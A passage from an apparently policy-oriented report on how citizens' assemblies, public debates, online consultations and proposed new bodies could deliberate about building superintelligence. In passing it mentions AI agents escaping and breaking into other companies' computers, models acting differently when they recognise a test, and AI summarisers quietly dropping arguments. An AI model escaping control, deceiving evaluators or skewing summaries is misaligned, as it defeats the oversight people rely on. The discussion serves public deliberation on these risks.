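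Petit and Oleart also mention the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that even a perfectly run assembly asks everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they didn't choose. This is a strong reason not to let an assembly make the final decision, but a weaker objection to an assembly that publishes its reasons and leaves the decision to parliament or a referendum, as in Ireland.

### Scoring the discussion

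Organisers often measure quality by asking members what they thought. The Swiss members rated respect in the discussions at 10.1 out of 11 and were even happier with the final report. These scores show that members felt well treated, but not whether anyone challenged mistakes, because people can enjoy a discussion in which nobody does.

One stricter measure is the Discourse Quality Index, for which researchers read transcripts and score each speech on criteria such as whether the speaker gives reasons, appeals to the common good, and treats other people's arguments with respect.

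The Deliberative Reason Index measures how well people's conclusions fit their reasons. Members answer questions about their reasons and rank a set of policies, and researchers then compare every pair of members (780 pairs in a group of 40). Suppose two members agree closely about the dangers of AI, with an agreement score of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, but disagree somewhat about what to do, with a score of −0.2. The gap between the scores is 1.0. If discussion raises their agreement about policy to 0.7, the gap falls to 0.1. Smaller gaps across all pairs give the group a better score.

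*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. If every member of a panel became one point more trusting of AI, the average would change a lot, but the same people would still agree with each other. That might mean the members had all absorbed the same message, whereas new patterns of agreement would suggest that they had listened to one another.

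None of these measures show whether the members were right, because a group could reason consistently from a false belief about how easy AI is to control.

### What an assembly should leave to others

An assembly can take its time considering how much risk people should accept. It is badly suited to finding out why an AI agent escaped, which takes specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. It is also too slow to manage the emergency afterwards, when the agent may have broken into another company's computers. Belgium's assembly held its first weekend 46 days after the invitations went out, and its members approved their final text 57 days after that.

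Members can still set limits in advance for an emergency. They might recommend that a developer that loses control of an agent be required to stop all similar tests until an outside evaluator lets it resume. Officials would then know what the public expects and could act within hours. A later assembly could judge whether officials had kept to those limits.

This division of work is difficult because values and facts are hard to separate. If members say that a 0.1% chance of extinction is acceptable, officials still need a way to measure that chance, and any test will sometimes be wrong. A strict test might stop many harmless systems, and a lenient one might let a deadly system through. Balancing these two errors is a value judgment, but members can't make it without learning how the tests work.

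Experts can also have conflicts of interest. If a developer blames an AI's escape on one careless employee, an assembly may be quicker than a committee of the developer's former colleagues to ask who benefits from that explanation. Leaving the diagnosis to experts is therefore sound as long as assembly members may question it and demand a second opinion.

### Using AI to run the assembly

Besides translating and summarising, AI can add live captions, sort hundreds of questions for witnesses, and turn a dense briefing into a podcast, all of which could make an assembly cheaper and easier to join. Older software groups people by how they vote on short statements, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* suggests that language models could also consider what people say in their own words. A Brussels jury on AI's role in distributing electricity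 during shortages used generative AI tools in its own discussions, according to *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* (2026).

Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish tools that strengthen people's ability to deliberate from tools that do the work for them. Translation strengthens deliberation by letting members respond to each other directly. An AI that summarises a discussion and presents the result as "what you said" does the work for them, and practitioners compare it to a layer of plastic wrap between people and their own ideas. The same tool can be useful or harmful depending on who checks it. A draft summary is a reasonable starting point if members correct it together, but not if it goes straight into the final report.

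The danger is greater when AI is the subject. The best models come from the companies that the assembly may decide to restrict, and a model that leaves a few awkward arguments out of each summary could change the result without anyone noticing or intending it. Some members may also believe that advanced AI could manipulate people, so asking them to trust an AI moderator assumes an answer to part of what they came to discuss.

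AI moderators could also skew who joins the assembly. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people who saw AI as risky were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. People who saw large benefits in AI preferred the AI-run discussion. An assembly that advertised AI moderators would therefore discourage the people most worried about superintelligence from joining, making minority views even more likely to be missing.

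*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) points out that public institutions are also poorly prepared to supervise these tools. In Belgium, the organisers tried AI transcription in some groups and it didn't work. The Swiss members deliberated without AI and were proud of it. An assembly on superintelligence should mostly follow the Swiss example, using AI for translation and captions that a human checks, and having people moderate the discussions, summarise them and write the recommendations.

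## Public debates, lectures and online consultations

People can organise a public debate, lecture or online consultation without waiting for a government to convene an assembly. They can start within weeks, ask any question they like and let anyone take part. But participants are self-selected, organisers cannot force companies to hand over documents, and officials and developers do not have to reply.

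Doha Debates' *Is humanity ready for the intelligence explosion?* (2026) was a 79-minute town hall about superintelligence, with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and the futurist Max More among the speakers. The organisers assumed that superintelligence is possible and asked whether ethics and institutions could keep up, although they were free to ask whether anyone should build it.

Open forums can also reach people who would never watch a Senate hearing. According to *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026), the AI critic Joe Allen told a hard-right audience in Texas on 9 September 2026 that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken into other companies. That is a strange way to describe an escaped AI agent, but it connected the subject to immigration, which this audience already cared about.

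### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human survival. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected beforehand. One objection was that models trained on human writing may be unusually good at understanding what people want. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

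Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys in a way that let the two men match their answers. The main questions were:

- How likely is future AI to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded? (People chose one of seven bands, from under 5% to above 95%.)
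- How confident are you in that answer, from 1 to 5?
- Do you agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war?

The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people answered in bands and a few crossing from "40–60%" to "60–80%" moved the median by a whole band. 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice. Average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0. The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

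The second survey also asked how much people had known about the arguments before they came:

| Prior knowledge | People | Raised their estimate | Gave the same answer | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
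| Everyone, including one person who knew nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

These groups had started with similar estimates, so the talk seems to have affected newcomers most. Perhaps they had the most to learn, or perhaps people who know little about a subject tend to follow a confident speaker. The experts' estimates moved the other way, but only two experts changed theirs.

The survey is very weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and half of those who came are missing from the results. AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5%. Some of the Harvard audience may also have felt that they ought to report more worry after hearing Soares, even though their answers were anonymous. The talk's own speaker and moderator measured its effect.

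Kestin and Soares had no control group. Random changes of mind would not produce 29 rises and only 6 falls, so something about the evening probably raised people's estimates, but nobody can tell whether the quality of the arguments was the cause. The most useful control would be a similar audience that heard an equally fluent speaker argue that the danger is small. If that audience's estimates fell by 6 points, it would suggest that people move towards the view of whoever spoke to them last.

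### Debates with a vote before and after

The best-known public debate on AI and existential risk took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement. Short rebuttals, about 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements followed.

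Before the Munk Debate on artificial intelligence, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, because the side that gains votes wins even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

The result is weaker than it looks. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and nobody outside knows how many people replied, as von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, points out. The side that starts ahead also has more supporters to lose. Suppose that one person in ten on each side switched, so that neither team was more persuasive than the other. Support for the motion would become:

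67 − 6.7 + 3.3 = 63.6%

That rounds to the reported 64%. In this example, 10% of the audience changed their minds, although the totals moved by only 3 points. The totals therefore don't show how many people changed their minds, but Munk Debates announced that only 3% had.

Listeners can also come away with the wrong facts, because debate speakers may not be questioned about their sources as they would be in court. Von Wendt, who followed the debate closely and tabulated each speaker's views, first wrote that Bengio put the existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio replied that the figure was for superhuman AI, not extinction, and that he had got it by asking researchers at a workshop for a show of hands.

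A later debate in San Francisco shifted opinion much more, though it asked whether the truth would survive AI, not whether humans would. In an audience of 900, 68% began as optimists. By the end, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the author Nicholas Carr had persuaded 23% of the audience, about a third of the optimists, to join the pessimists, according to The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco*.

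A large swing may only show which side argued better, not whether Bengio and Tegmark were right about the danger.

The broadcaster and former poker player Liv Boeree has tried an "anti-debate", a format that gives speakers less reason to score points. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball first argued in the usual way about whether government should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view, criticise his own, and look for a solution both could accept. An audience learns more from this than from a vote because it finds out which objections each speaker takes seriously. The format requires two people willing to criticise their own views in public.

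### How software groups opinions online

An online consultation can include far more people than a hall. The best-known software for it is Pol.is, which Taiwan's government used in 2015 when it was working out rules for Uber. It works like this:

1. The organiser asks a question and supplies a few short statements to start with.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own, but they can't reply to anyone else's, which leaves little room for abuse.
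3. The software compares everyone's votes and puts people who vote alike into the same group. It doesn't need to know their age, party or job.
4. It then looks for statements that win support in every group, not just from the largest number of people.

For the last step, the software can multiply each statement's support in one group by its support in the others. Suppose 80 participants are in a group that is worried about AI and 20 are in a group that is enthusiastic about it:

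| Statement | Support among the 80 | Support among the 20 | Support overall | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody should ever build superintelligence" | 95% | 5% | 77% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| "Outsiders should inspect every frontier developer" | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.53 |

A simple count would put the ban first, but the score across groups puts inspections far ahead because both groups want them. Scoring across groups also makes the result harder for a campaign to manipulate, since sending in another thousand supporters mostly enlarges an existing group.

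However, the method favours the statements that divide people least. "AI should benefit everyone" would score very well without resolving any disagreement, while the summary might omit the question of whether to build superintelligence at all because people disagree about it. Organisers should therefore publish the statements that divided the groups as well as those that united them. Participants also never have to give a reason or answer an objection, so the method is closer to polling than to deliberation.

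### Consultations run by AI developers

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Pol.is to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained a research model on them. About half of these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model, Claude.

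So members of the public had a small but traceable effect on a product, which is more than many government consultations achieve. When the project asked the public about AI risks the same year, OpenAI promised only to listen. In both cases the developer agreed to the question and decided what to do with the answers. No developer seems to have asked the public whether it should build superintelligence, and one that did would not have to follow the answer.

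### Team Mirai

Team Mirai, a political party founded in 2025 by the engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno, has connected this kind of consultation to Japan's parliament. The party won a seat in the upper house in July 2025 and eleven in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote, according to *Supercooperation* (2026), a workshop summary from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Someone who wants a law changed describes the problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the AI's summary only if the person confirms it is accurate. If enough other people support the idea, it becomes an official proposal, which the party's legislators may introduce as a bill.

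Many of the bills are small and uncontroversial, such as offering men the HPV vaccine. On divisive questions, the party holds a direct vote rather than taking its own position, and it doesn't act without a consensus. A proposal to ban superintelligence would therefore probably fail unless most people already agreed with it.

People who build such tools acknowledge their limits. At the workshop in Seoul in July 2026, 57 participants used Pol.is to vote on 33 statements. They agreed most widely with the statement that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail when faced with real political incentives.

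### AI agents that stand in for people

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have tested a more radical idea, in which people send an AI agent to argue for them. In November 2026 Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, reported an experiment with 746 Americans. Participants helped divide a budget among four priorities on subjects such as deepfakes, privacy and cybersecurity. None of the subjects was extinction. Each person tried three methods and rated them:

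| Method | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The person argued directly with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An AI agent interviewed the person, then argued for them | 6.9 |
| A single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues calculate that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. On the simpler ratings in the table, they closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap. Nobody in the experiment deliberated with another person. When the researchers asked people to imagine doing so, half preferred that and half an agent.

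The researchers found the main fault when they ran thousands of discussions among agents representing simulated people. They scored how closely each group's final budget matched what a person wanted, with 100 for a perfect match. If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chooses 25/25/25/25, a fifth of the money goes where that person didn't want it, so the score is 80.

In a set of 6,000 discussions, having an agent in the group raised a person's score by about 6 points. Each ten extra words per message that the person told the agent to write added another 0.36 points. Telling an agent to write 100 words per message instead of 10 therefore added about 3 points, half as much as having an agent at all. Agents also had more influence when their owners told them to be less cooperative and when they happened to speak later. In a separate test of models from five companies,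 agents running on Claude had the most influence and those running on Mistral had the least.

None of this should matter in a fair discussion. A lobby group that learned the right instructions could give them to all its members. 80% of the participants were moderately or extremely worried about that kind of manipulation.

### Has anyone deliberated?

The case for using agents is that most people will never sit on a citizens' assembly, and few have time to study AI policy. An agent could represent each of them in hundreds of discussions. It could also read a developer's confidential incident reports, which the company would not show thousands of strangers, and argue about them on that person's behalf.

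The objection to using agents this way is that it isn't public deliberation, because their owners don't take part. An agent can report what its owner thought in an interview, but not what the owner would have thought after hearing a good argument from a stranger. If the purpose of asking the public is to find out whether people consent to a risk of extinction, a discussion none of them attended is weak evidence that they do.

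In the experiment, participants later changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent argued for them, compared with 15.4 when they argued for themselves. This suggests that people can learn something from a debate they didn't join, as long as they see what happened in it. Habermolt, a system built in Singapore, keeps people more involved by letting them read what their agent has said and correct it at any time.

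Using simulated people in consultations is harder to defend. Anthis and colleagues had agents representing simulated people write rules for swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended as early as possible because the agents already agreed. Real people disagree about AI far more, and a government that relied on such a simulation might conclude that nobody objected. The researchers don't claim that their simulated people predict what real people would do, and they recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

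When the topic is superintelligence, AI agents would be most useful before people meet to discuss it. They could search for arguments nobody has thought of, or draft ten versions of a question for people to criticise. Their votes should not count as anyone's consent.

### How to tell that only the convinced came

The easiest way to check whether an audience is representative is to hold a vote before anyone speaks and compare it with a national poll that used the same wording. At Harvard, 93% of the audience agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. For debates on whether companies should build superintelligence, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a more recent poll, from October 2026, in which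 more than half of US voters were opposed. If 95% of an audience is opposed before the first speech, it does not represent those voters, and the event is effectively a rally.

A matching vote doesn't prove that the audience is representative, since the audience may still be much richer or better educated than the country. If the questions from the floor are all about how to stop superintelligence or how to profit from it, and nobody asks whether the speaker is right, the doubters probably didn't attend. Other bad signs are that the organisers advertised only to their own supporters, or that they published the closing vote without the opening one.

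Organisers can avoid much of this by co-hosting the event with a group that disagrees with them. Each side would choose its own speaker and invite its members, and both would agree on the wording of the vote. If the other side refuses, the organisers can still hold the event, but they should publish the refusal alongside the result.

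## Proposals for new deliberative bodies

Several people have proposed new bodies to debate superintelligence, including a special committee of Congress, an independent commission and a global citizens' assembly, because existing venues are limited. The organizers of a public lecture cannot obtain a company's documents, and a Senate subcommittee on disasters is unlikely to spend six months on whether anyone should build superintelligence. Two experiments from 1976 help in judging these proposals: a US plan for a "science court", which failed, and a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which dealt successfully with a technology that many people feared.

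### A joint committee of Congress

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* says that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". In November 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, proposed a joint select committee, a special-purpose committee with members from both the House and the Senate. It argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) that the threat from automated AI research is serious and urgent enough to justify decisive action.

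A joint committee can overcome divided jurisdictions only if Congress lets it consider bills as well as hold hearings. Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) called in December for a joint committee with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight", like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. Only the two chambers can pass a law, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came close to having that power. It had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. Both chambers sent it their atomic energy bills, which avoided disputes over which older committee was in charge.

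Congress used a different method in 2011, when it gave a joint select committee less than four months to find a way to cut the federal deficit. Both chambers promised to vote on any plan the committee agreed on, without amendments or a filibuster. Its twelve members, six from each party, failed to agree on a plan.

A committee on AI could combine the atomic committee's control over bills with the deficit committee's deadline and guaranteed vote. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats next year, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), but they need 60 to end a filibuster. A guaranteed vote would let a simple majority pass the committee's bill. But some Republicans would have to accept that procedure in advance, because they could filibuster the proposal to create it. President Trump could also veto the bill.

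A Senate-only committee would be easier to set up because the House would not have to agree. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan one in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper put the idea to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals to lead the Senate Democrats, in his November letter. Van Hollen had made regulating AI a key part of his campaign (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). Hickenlooper's committee would "complement" the existing ones, which would avoid a fight with their chairs, but bills would still have to go through those committees.

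Members debating automated AI research could start with measures that already have supporters. Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement. A milder measure, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have federal scientists track how far AI can improve itself, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States and China jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. A committee with subpoena power could first find out how much research each company's systems do without human direction, then propose a limit that inspectors could check.

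*What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) proposes that Congress rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, the in-house technology think tank it lost in 1995. The old office cost about $20 million a year. Forty staff at $200,000 each, including benefits, would cost only $8 million a year. Recruiting people who understand frontier models would be harder than funding them.

Members of the atomic committee came to see themselves as champions of nuclear power and did much of their work in secret, and Congress did not abolish the committee until 1977. A committee on AI could develop the same problems, since its members would gain influence as the industry grew. Public hearings and a fixed closing date would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

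### An independent commission

A commission can include people from outside Congress. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes one made up of committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts, with six months to produce a first report. It would answer four questions:

- What must the federal government be able to do, and what should it do in an emergency?
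- What are developers and users of AI responsible for, and who enforces it?
- How should information about risks reach regulators?
- Which international agreements are most urgent?

None of these instructions covers whether anyone should build superintelligence, and Baird wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. A commission that followed them might write sensible rules for the AI race without considering whether to stop it. Congress could fix this by also asking the commission whether companies should be allowed to develop superintelligence, and under what conditions.

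Baird does not mention subpoenas or a budget, but one of her precedents, the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, had both. The commission had ten members, five from each party, and none held federal office. It could subpoena witnesses and documents, interviewed more than 1,200 people and cost about $15 million. Congress turned many of its recommendations into law in December 2004.

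That commission took 20 months. An AI commission that started in January 2027 and took as long would report in September 2028, later than some forecasters expect superintelligence to arrive. Baird responds that good work can have an effect before the final report. In 2002 she helped convene a private task force that took less than six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence, and agencies began to use the plan while the official commission was still working.

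In the 1970s, the judge Thomas Berger led a three-year Canadian inquiry into whether a gas pipeline should be built through the Mackenzie Valley in the far north. He held hearings in 35 communities, heard from nearly 1,000 residents, and got public money for groups that could not afford experts. In 1977 he recommended a ten-year delay, and the government did not approve the pipeline. Berger had time for this because the companies could not start building without a permit, which they did not yet have. AI developers need no permit to train a model, so they could finish training one before a similar inquiry ended.

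### A permanent citizens' assembly

Most citizens' assemblies close once they have reported, which is awkward for a subject that changes every few months. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent system since 2019. A council of 24 residents, chosen by lot for 18-month terms, picks the topics. Separate assemblies of 25 to 50 people then make recommendations, and the regional parliament must give reasons for any it rejects.

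A national council on AI could work the same way. If a company announced that its systems now directed their own research, the council could call an assembly without first persuading a minister. France's 150-member climate convention cost about €5.4 million. At the same cost per member, two 100-person assemblies a year would cost about €7 million.

Lobbyists would soon learn the names of the 24 people who control the agenda, and members could come to depend on the officials who brief them. The Belgian system limits both problems by replacing members regularly and having other people answer the questions they set. It does not give anyone the power to call developers, but a parliament could let the citizens on the council choose the witnesses and agree to summon any company that refused their invitation.

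### A global citizens' assembly

A national assembly leaves out most of the people whom superintelligence might kill. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public involvement in technology, used interviews and workshops to develop ways for people around the world to deliberate about AI. Its report offers five templates. The Living Library summarises the report, and in *OpenGovHub discussion* Davies describes how each template would work.

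| Template | How it would work | Who would receive the results |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels meet before a summit or scientific report and send delegates | Governments at the summit, or the report's writers |
| Global assembly | People chosen by lot from many countries deliberate together, while communities run their own assemblies | Policymakers and the wider public |
| Distributed dialogue | Local organisations hold discussions in a common format, and a global report combines them | Local authorities and international bodies |
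| Collective intelligence | Large numbers of people take part on digital platforms | Companies and policymakers |
| Commissioning body | An expert group pays existing assemblies to consider AI | Whoever already listens to those assemblies |

The global assembly suits superintelligence best, because people from rival countries would hear the same evidence and have to answer each other. The deliberative review would be easier to arrange, since the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue already have set dates. The commissioning body looks least useful here, because no existing assembly has human extinction as its subject, though a climate assembly could sensibly examine AI's electricity use, the kind of example Davies gives.

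In 2021, 100 people chosen by lot from many countries met online for 68 hours to discuss climate change, which showed that selecting participants by lot worldwide is possible. The Paris summit's online consultation and the UN's call for written submissions before Geneva resembled parts of the templates, but their participants volunteered rather than being chosen by lot. Landemore and Tang's 2026 proposal for an assembly on the pace of AI is closer to the second template.

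An assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. That is fair to individuals, but Congress could easily dismiss a recommendation from a body with so few Americans. Members from China might also be afraid to contradict their government, though secret ballots and anonymous transcripts would help. To make up for the small number of Americans, the assembly could work alongside national assemblies in the United States and China that answered the same question. If all three asked for a pause, neither government could easily claim that only the other country's people wanted one.

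### The science court

Any of these bodies would have to decide which experts to believe. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for settling disputes over scientific facts. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, describes what became of it. Allan Mazur, a sociologist, had thought of something similar himself and later helped Kantrowitz to develop the plan, which worked like this:

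1. Scientists on each side of a dispute list the facts they rely on.
2. They set aside the facts that both sides accept.
3. They argue about the rest in front of scientists from other fields, who act as judges.
4. The judges report which claims are right, or say that nobody can tell yet. They do not recommend a policy.

For example, the judges might decide how many cancers a certain dose of radiation would cause, but not whether cheap electricity was worth them.

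President Ford's administration set up a task force to explore the idea. In May 1976 it had not yet chosen a dispute for a trial run, according to Physics Today (1976). The task force published its plan that August in *Science Court Experiment* (1976). About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters then met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as the best-known critic and ended up supporting a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the main scientific societies had also endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter became president days later. His advisers had other priorities, and the plan faded away.

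The name "science court", which a journalist coined, did not help the proposal, and critics were soon warning of a supreme court that would decree what was true. Mazur noticed a more lasting problem when he and Kantrowitz held small trials at universities. The side losing the political argument always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. Developers can currently build what they like, so they would have little to gain from a science court on superintelligence, while campaigners for a pause would probably gladly take part.

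Mazur's trials were still useful. In one dispute, over whether high-voltage power lines harm health, opposing scientists had testified at the same hearings for three years without discussing their disagreements directly. Mazur asked the critics of the lines for a list of factual claims and sent it to the other side, who called the claims vague and untestable. The critics rewrote them, and their opponents found most of the new versions much clearer. In general, Mazur found that opponents disagreed on fewer points than they had thought.

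### Judging forecasts

Nobody had the data to settle any of the disagreements that remained in Mazur's trials. He concluded that the judges were unnecessary. A referee could instead help the two sides publish separate lists of the facts they agreed on and the facts they disputed.

A science court would be of limited use for superintelligence, because experts disagree more about what will happen than about what they have seen. It could examine whether today's models behave differently when they recognise a test, since both sides could study the same records. But it could not settle whether people would lose control of a superintelligence, because nobody has one to study. Judges would have to report that the answer is unknown, and some politicians would take that to mean there is no danger.

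A referee could ask the experts for predictions that events will soon test. Even then, agreement might come slowly. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a runaway intelligence explosion at 70% and another puts it at 10%. They agree on a warning sign that has an 80% chance of appearing within a year if an explosion is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, each expert should multiply their odds by four (80 ÷ 20):

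| | First expert | Second expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| After one sign | 90% | 31% | 59 points |
| After three independent signs | 99% | 88% | 12 points |

Both experts become more worried after the first sign, but they disagree almost as much as before. By the time three signs have appeared, it might be too late to act on them.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI and published the results in 2024. One group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

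Mazur's version, without judges, therefore seems the better choice for AI. It could give a citizens' assembly a reliable list of what both sides accept, which would save the members days of confusion, but it would not produce a probability of extinction.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

While federal officials were planning a science court, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, were already judging a dispute over recombinant DNA research, in which scientists put DNA from one organism into another. The research was only a few years old, and some biologists feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. About 150 scientists had met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work with precautions, but the public had no part in that decision.

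Harvard then planned a special laboratory for the research, with P3 containment, the third of four safety levels. A local weekly newspaper published an exposé, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. High school students sang "This Land is Your Land" and professors from Harvard and MIT testified, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. At a second packed hearing on 7 July, councillors voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to all research at the P3 and P4 levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the halt by three months.

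The councillors also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the third. He also rejected a board of scientists because scientists were already divided on the issue and it would be hard to find undecided ones. Baird's commission on AI, which would include developers, might have both problems.

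Sullivan instead chose local people, including a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital, a public health nurse, a former mayor who ran a business, and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. His letter puts the membership at nine, including the city's health commissioner as chairman, while Cambridge Day puts it at seven. None of the members had done biological research.

Sullivan's main question for the board was whether P3 research on recombinant DNA might harm public health in the city. He also asked it to look into practical matters, such as how well the containment worked, who would check that laboratories followed the rules, and what would happen in a fire. People can ask good questions about these things without a degree in biology. The board could hire scientific consultants, request laboratory plans and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT, and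 take questions from residents.

It met twice a week for four months. Members ran it like a jury, hearing from scientists on both sides. According to Cambridge Day, the supporters of the research argued more smoothly and also had more support from the existing data.

In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, under the federal government's new safety guidelines and some extra rules of its own. Scientists on both sides praised the board, which is better evidence of a fair process than praise from the winning side alone. George Wald, a Nobel Prize winner who opposed the research, said the members had "exercised sober judgement". The Harvard Crimson reported that Matthew Meselson, the chairman of Harvard's biochemistry department, who supported the research, was also impressed.

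The Cambridge city council made the recommendations law in February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The law went further than the federal guidelines, for example by requiring safety training for workers and seats for laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees (National Library of Medicine). A new citizens' committee took over monitoring the research, and three former board members advised it to begin with a broad review (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

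The feared epidemics did not happen, and the federal government later relaxed its guidelines. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) credits the hearing with helping Cambridge become the world's centre of biotechnology. That may overstate its role, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway. But the halt clearly did not ruin the industry, and clear local rules may have helped companies that wanted to avoid another dispute with residents.

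### What Cambridge had that AI lacks

The board had no subpoena power but did not need it, because the council had stopped the research and Harvard and MIT could best restart it by answering the board's questions. No city has that kind of power over a frontier developer, which could train its next model somewhere else.

The members also had a narrow question. They had to decide whether one level of genetic engineering research was safe enough for one city, not whether genetic engineering was good for humanity. "Should anyone build superintelligence?" is far too broad for four months of evening meetings, but organisers can ask narrower questions, such as "Should companies let AI systems direct research into their successors during the next year, and with what safeguards?"

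Time is the hardest condition to reproduce. The research was halted for about six months, so it had not advanced when the board finished. AI developers would keep working while a new board deliberated, and at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, they would make as much progress in six months as they previously made in a year.

A government could provide both the power and the time by requiring a permit for certain training runs and withholding it until the body had reported. Harvard's scientists had to accept a similar delay. Without such a rule, most of the new bodies would have to rely on developers' goodwill, as this comparison against the five powers of a venue shows.

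| Body | Compel evidence | Test it by questioning | Admit ordinary people | Reach a decision | Bind developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee of Congress | Yes, with subpoena power | Yes, by members | Mostly by invitation | Yes, on a bill | Only if the bill becomes law |
| Independent commission | If Congress allows it | Yes | As witnesses | Yes, as a recommendation | No |
| Permanent national assembly | Only with parliament's help | Yes | As members | Yes, as a recommendation | No |
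| Global assembly | No | Yes, with willing witnesses | As members | Yes, as a recommendation | No |
| Science court | No | Yes, by opposing experts | As audience | On facts only | No |
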